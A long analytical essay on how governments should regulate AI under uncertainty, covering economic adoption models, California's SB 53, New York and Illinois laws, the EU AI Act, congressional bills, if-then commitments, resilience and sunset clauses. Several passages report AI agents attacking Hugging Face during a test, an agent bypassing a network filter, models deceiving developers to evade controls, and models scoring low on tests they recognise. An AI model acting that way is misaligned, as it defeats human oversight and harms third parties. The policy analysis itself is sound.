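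In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and the disaster would take an average of 20 years to appear. Half of the industries using it couldn't switch back, and each would suffer damage of one to five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, every industry should be using it after about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

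By the model's formula, the first industries should adopt a faster technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18. But the riskiest industries should wait longer, because the damage grows with the technology's power. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefit lies in the distant future anyway. However, people who die before then would miss that benefit, and the model doesn't count the lives that AI might save.

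Acemoglu and Lensman say their results depend on their assumptions and should be interpreted cautiously. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner, though still gradually. If regulation could prevent misuse, fast adoption might be best. Companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore conclude that a government can improve matters with a policy narrower than a general pause, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous uses until it has proved fairly safe elsewhere.

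The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and shows that the model's advice can reverse if people learn only from real use.

Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 10 a year but has a 26% chance of also doing damage of 40 a year. On average it loses 0.4 in the first year, so a government that expected to learn nothing would keep it out. But if a year of full use would reveal any damage, the government could then withdraw the system if it was harmful and keep it otherwise. The second year would bring an average of 0.74 × 10, or 7.4, for a two-year total of 7, so the information would be worth the expected loss in the first year.

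If the system can't be withdrawn, adopting it everywhere loses 0.8 over the two years. Adopting it in only half the country gives an even chance of detecting any damage and limits how much of it becomes permanent, for an expected gain of about 1.4. Gans finds more generally that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use should make optimists adopt more slowly and may lead pessimists to adopt faster.

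This is a good argument for letting people try AI tutors or customer service agents, since a laboratory can't show how millions of people will change their behaviour. Gans has in mind harms such as job losses and misinformation. His argument is much weaker for engineered pathogens and loss of control, because people might discover the danger only through a disaster. For those dangers, a government has to rely on something closer to lab learning, despite the evaluation gap. It should ask whether anyone is doing the research, since waiting alone won't produce the evidence.

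### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth, but he leaves out learning. In his first model, each year of using AI raises incomes by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to further growth, so at some point they should stop using AI.

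When people should stop using AI depends mainly on their relative risk aversion. If it is 1, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and the cumulative risk of extinction would be 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all at either level of risk aversion.

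In his second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the technology. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figure for unlimited income is surprisingly low when risk aversion is 2 because, on Jones's scale, a year of life is already worth 6 at today's average income and can never be worth more than 7, however rich someone gets. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the gain from 6 to 7 anyway. Few people would risk their lives for the little that unlimited income would add.

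In Jones's model, halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. People would accept a much larger risk for that than for more money, because longer life is the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. Bostrom's calculation gave even higher limits on acceptable risk because it used lifespans of 1,400 years. Giving more weight to future generations doesn't necessarily lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. At a risk aversion of 2, with unlimited income, it lowers that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI does, because every later generation would live longer too.

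In Jones's model, higher risk aversion leads to more caution about extinction, but in the model of Gollier and colleagues, risk aversion above 1 weakens the argument for acting early that rests on what people may learn later. These results are compatible because someone may have good reason to avoid a large risk now even if the prospect of better evidence later doesn't strengthen that reason.

Jones acknowledges two important omissions. His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out safety research, which might make it best to delay AI until the risk has fallen as far as it can. His limits on acceptable risk apply after that point, so someone who accepts a 4.9% risk should still wait if a year of inexpensive research would reduce it to 2%. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a blog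 post that adds pauses to Jones's model, shows how fragile such results can be. Its author reported a coding error in August 2025, and with the corrected program, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

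## Rules that gather evidence or take effect when it appears

Waiting for evidence helps only if the evidence arrives before the disaster. A government can make this more likely by passing laws that require developers to produce evidence. It can also pass laws that take effect only when the evidence appears.

### Process rules and substantive rules

In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Officials who don't know whether an ingredient is harmful have a reason to delay banning it, but not to delay requiring the label, which helps researchers find out who has been eating what. Casper and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI.

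They propose fifteen measures to produce the missing evidence:

- *A government institute* would study AI risks and evaluate models.
- *Nine duties to document* would make developers register their models, describe their intended uses, assess risks, commission outside assessments, plan how to reduce risks, monitor models after release, and record their security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures.
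- *Two measures on access* would publish redacted versions of these documents and let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies.
- *The remaining three* would label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require incident reports.

In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States only one, the institute.

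The distinction also affects how accurate a law's threshold must be. Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which is a crude measure of danger. A badly chosen threshold may keep a useful product off the market if the law bans models above it, but leads only to some unnecessary paperwork if developers just have to register them. Casper and colleagues therefore think crude thresholds are acceptable for process rules, such as registration, until governments can evaluate the models themselves.

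Some rules are hard to classify. A duty to commission an outside assessment looks like a process rule, but if the developer can't release the model until the assessor has finished, it also limits what the developer may release.

### Whether process rules are cheap

Casper and colleagues say that process rules usually burden companies far less than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. The expense does seem small for large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 4% for one with $500 million, the level at which the heaviest duties in California and Illinois begin.

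The benefit of a rule that gathers evidence depends on whether anyone acts on the information. Suppose a danger has a 10% probability of being real, the disaster would cost 1,000, and a substantive rule costing 50 would prevent it, for a net saving of 950. Suppose also that incident reports raise the government's chance of recognising a real danger in time from 20% to 40%. The reports save 10% × 20% × 950, or 19 on average. If the government would act on only half of the warnings, they save 9.5, and if it would ignore them all, they save nothing.

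These rules can have drawbacks besides expense. An outside assessment may delay a release, and a published account of a company's security may help thieves. People also write less candidly when their words may be used against them. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns engineers against describing a product's dangers in emails, because a plaintiff's lawyer may read them to a jury. They conclude that the law has to require the documents, since companies won't volunteer them. But a company that expects its risk assessment to appear in court may have lawyers write it, and the assessment may then reveal very little.

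Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses in American aviation, and pilots who report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. The programme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. An AI law could likewise protect companies that promptly report a near miss. This would make it harder to hold them liable for what they reported, so legislators would have to decide whether getting the information matters more than being able to sue.

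Companies also worry that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only because the evidence persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't be shielded from information. Their reply is right but incomplete, because a frightening report can also persuade legislators to pass a bad law. The claim that these rules impose only a slight burden is convincing for registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but less convincing for compulsory assessments before release.

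### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, contained both kinds of rule. It would have required safety plans and audits, and forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, when a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

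He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more public disclosure about the most advanced models, third-party assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It also argued that evidence isn't limited to observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead the group, and Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, evidently didn't consider disclosure rules highly committal, since both had signed the 2024 statement that asked for a high standard of evidence before highly committal policy.

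Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as stricter. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the law doesn't forbid them to release any model.

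SB 53 still selects models by size, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on size. This fits the argument that crude thresholds do less harm in process rules. Since nobody had found a better way to identify dangerous models by then, it also suggests that the law became acceptable mainly because it required less.

As a way to gather evidence, California's law is weakest in its definition of a "critical safety incident". Developers must report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt, and the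 agents were taking part in a hacking test. A lawyer could therefore argue that the law didn't require a report of the most informative AI incident so far.

The reports the state does receive are exempt from its public records law. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary without company names. Outside researchers will learn how many incidents there were, but perhaps not enough to work out why they happened.

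### What other laws demand before harm appears

New York and Illinois adopted most of California's approach, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three states. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

| Law | Duties before any harm | Outside check | Deadline for reporting incidents | Power to stop a model |
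|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risks of new models | Optional | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus regular filings on ownership | Optional | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York | Yearly audit | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models and reduce the risks found | Commission can evaluate models itself | Without undue delay | Yes |

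Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with those in California and New York, which rely on what developers report about themselves. Under the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the findings. The developer still chooses the auditor, who checks whether it has complied with the law and followed its own framework, even if that framework is undemanding.

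The EU AI Act goes furthest because it requires developers of the most capable models to both describe and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can demand further safeguards if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, and it can restrict or recall a model. This standard is well below proof of harm, and it gives officials much more discretion than they have in any of the three states.

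### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these rules. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would require public frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is harder than judging whether a company has followed its own framework.

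The bill would require developers to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably cover the Hugging Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill introduced on the same day, probably wouldn't, even though OpenAI had disclosed the attack two days earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the rival bill covers systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

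Both bills would let officials stop a model once they see a specified danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would rule out the kind of informal pressure the administration used in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which the department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model. Requiring a judge's approval protects the company better, but a hearing takes time, and the order would come too late if someone copied the model first.

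The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also have stopped states from imposing their own rules on the same subjects. The revised version that Trahan summarized on 19 November would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

Other members of Congress want substantive rules now. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill from Sanders and Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. These bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Wiblin notes that overriding a veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Congressional committees can gather some evidence without a new law by holding hearings and demanding documents.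 National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that leading House Democrats have already asked five developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a safeguard fixed in advance that takes effect when someone observes a stated capability or danger sign. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued for these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure users can't easily get that help from it. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer must delay releasing the model, or even building it.

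This kind of commitment can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice build such a weapon can accept it because she expects it to impose almost no burden, while someone who expects the danger next year gets a safeguard in time. Sixteen companies made a similar promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, agreeing to set risk thresholds and not to develop or release models that would exceed them.

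Agreeing on a response beforehand may also prevent a worse response later. Wiblin expects that after a severe incident, legislators who know little about AI would write laws for a furious public. They might do better to activate a rule drafted calmly in advance.

Companies and governments can prepare for some dangers and leave others until later. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recognises that developers must prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of a dangerous capability. It therefore concentrates on foreseeable capabilities and defers dangers that depend on more distant ones, while research continues. The plan assumes that progress is fairly continuous, leaving time to respond as new capabilities become foreseeable.

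Companies have mostly set their own trigger thresholds. California's law requires a large developer to explain how it defines its thresholds but doesn't set them. A company has an obvious reason to choose a threshold that its next model won't reach. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, which would help if the department had enough experts to judge the frameworks. Otherwise, it would probably copy the companies' thresholds.

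If a rule requires a safeguard once a model reaches a certain test score, that score must be low enough to leave time to build the safeguard. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, scores rise by 10 points a month, and the safeguard takes four months to build. The developer must start building it when the model scores 40. If progress doubles to 20 points a month, the developer must start at a score of zero, before the test shows any sign of danger. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it aimed to test its models each time their effective computation grew sixfold, which is often enough only if no dangerous capability appears and matures within one such step.

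The test must also measure what the model can really do. If models score 15 points too low because they recognise the test, or because the testers didn't know how to get their best performance, the warning in the original example comes six weeks late. After the inconclusive biological-weapons tests of 2025, companies in effect acted because they couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities. This trigger is safer than waiting until the capabilities are shown, but as tests become less informative, it will apply to almost every advanced model and resemble an ordinary precautionary rule.

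A company's promise to pause may not hold. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported, it replaced this with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise was becoming more likely to matter at the time.

There is a serious argument that a pause by only one developer could increase the total risk. Suppose three developers each create a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, or about 3% in total. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 2%. But if the other two rush to take its customers and their risk rises to 1.6% each, the total is about 3.2%. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and each of the three could use it. A law that bound all three would remove that excuse, though they could still point to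 developers abroad.

Companies do sometimes pause AI development, as OpenAI did in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent bypassed a network filter in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools, and would not resume until it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

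OpenAI gave something up by pausing, which is better evidence of good faith than a promise. But the pauses followed incidents, whereas an if-then commitment is meant to work before one happens. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when the new safeguards were good enough to start again.

SB 53 gives voluntary promises some legal force, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its published framework. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. A developer can also abandon a promise by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act's proposed fine of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would be harder to ignore.

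### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments should rely on controlling developers at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that policy should aim mainly at resilience. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they defended this view in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action.

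They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that officials expect but haven't observed. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose customer misuses its product. And it bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

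By this test, SB 53 is fairly ordinary. It anticipates harm, but it restricts little, and a legislature passed it in the usual way. The informal restrictions of June 2026 had all three marks if the worry was misuse by customers. The test is less helpful when an AI system acts on its own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions from any criminal, so a rule about containing them would burden the company directly responsible.

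Narayanan and Kapoor base their case against restriction on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Controlling these weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it has worked partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would therefore have to restrict more and more models, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction where the restrictions would stop.

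They also point out that past fears about dangerous information led to excessive proposals. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

Resilience means fixing the weaknesses that an attacker would exploit. Software companies pay people who report flaws, and for years automated tools have found flaws faster than any person could. Attackers could also use those tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the early years of the internet were painful, and that schools, hospitals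 and power grids will be at real risk from AI.

The most serious objection to resilience is that it assumes the harm is survivable, which extinction isn't. Proponents of resilience reply that restriction is brittle because it relies on a single point of control. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, a country that had relied on restriction would have no other defence.

Suppose a restriction keeps a dangerous model from 90% of would-be attackers, but there is a 30% chance that a cheaper method makes the restriction useless. On average, 37% of attackers get the model. They must then get past three separate defences, each of which stops 60% of them. If every attacker had the model, 6.4% would get past all three defences. The restriction lowers that to 2.4% on average. The possibility of a cheaper method is therefore a good reason to add other defences, but not to drop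 the restriction. This calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, but a sufficiently capable AI system might help an attacker past all three.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection about extinction, because a restriction that might fail can be better than nothing against a disaster that no defence could withstand. But some resilience measures also work as prevention. A laboratory that refuses suspicious DNA orders would obstruct both a terrorist and an AI system trying to make a pathogen. Secure computers would leave an escaped AI system with fewer machines to run on.

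Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a short delay in access to a new model could help by giving defenders time to prepare, so they would tolerate modest measures such as voluntary testing before release. But the delay is useful only if someone uses the time to repair systems such as hospitals' computers, and they admit that the US government is bad at this work. Resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can order a restriction alone. Restriction is therefore tempting, and the difficulty of building resilience is a practical weakness of their own proposal.

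### Sunset clauses and scheduled review

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A *scheduled review* requires someone to reconsider the law by a set date but leaves it in force. Both are meant to make early rules easier to correct.

Under a sunset clause, a rule expires unless its supporters assemble a majority to keep it, so opponents of a needless rule don't have to assemble one to repeal it. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But laws with expiry dates often outlast them. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the police new surveillance powers, 16 of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

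A sunset clause may also end a rule that is needed. In the earlier example, an AI rule had an even chance of surviving after it had proved needless. If a sunset clause lowers that chance to 10%, it saves 14.4 on average. But if the danger is real and the rule lapses, the disaster causes a loss of 1,000. Since the danger has a 10% probability, the clause is worth having only if a needed rule would lapse less than about 14% of the time. It is far from certain that renewal would be that reliable in a Senate where most bills need 60 votes, even with good evidence of danger.

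Sunset clauses work better for drastic powers that officials can renew quickly than for basic safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding of danger, so a company couldn't be kept shut down for years because of a scare that had passed.

Limits on regulation can expire too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The states would then have regained their powers unless Congress acted.

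A scheduled review is safer for safeguards that should stay in place while people study them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which models and companies the law covers. Illinois plans similar reports from 2029. These reviews only produce advice, so an outdated threshold will stay in force until legislators act.

An agency can change a threshold faster than a legislature can, but the direction in which it can move the threshold matters. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds, which would release companies from the law, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. California's legislators have acknowledged that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. If training becomes cheaper and such models fall below the threshold, a department that can only raise it would have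 to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.
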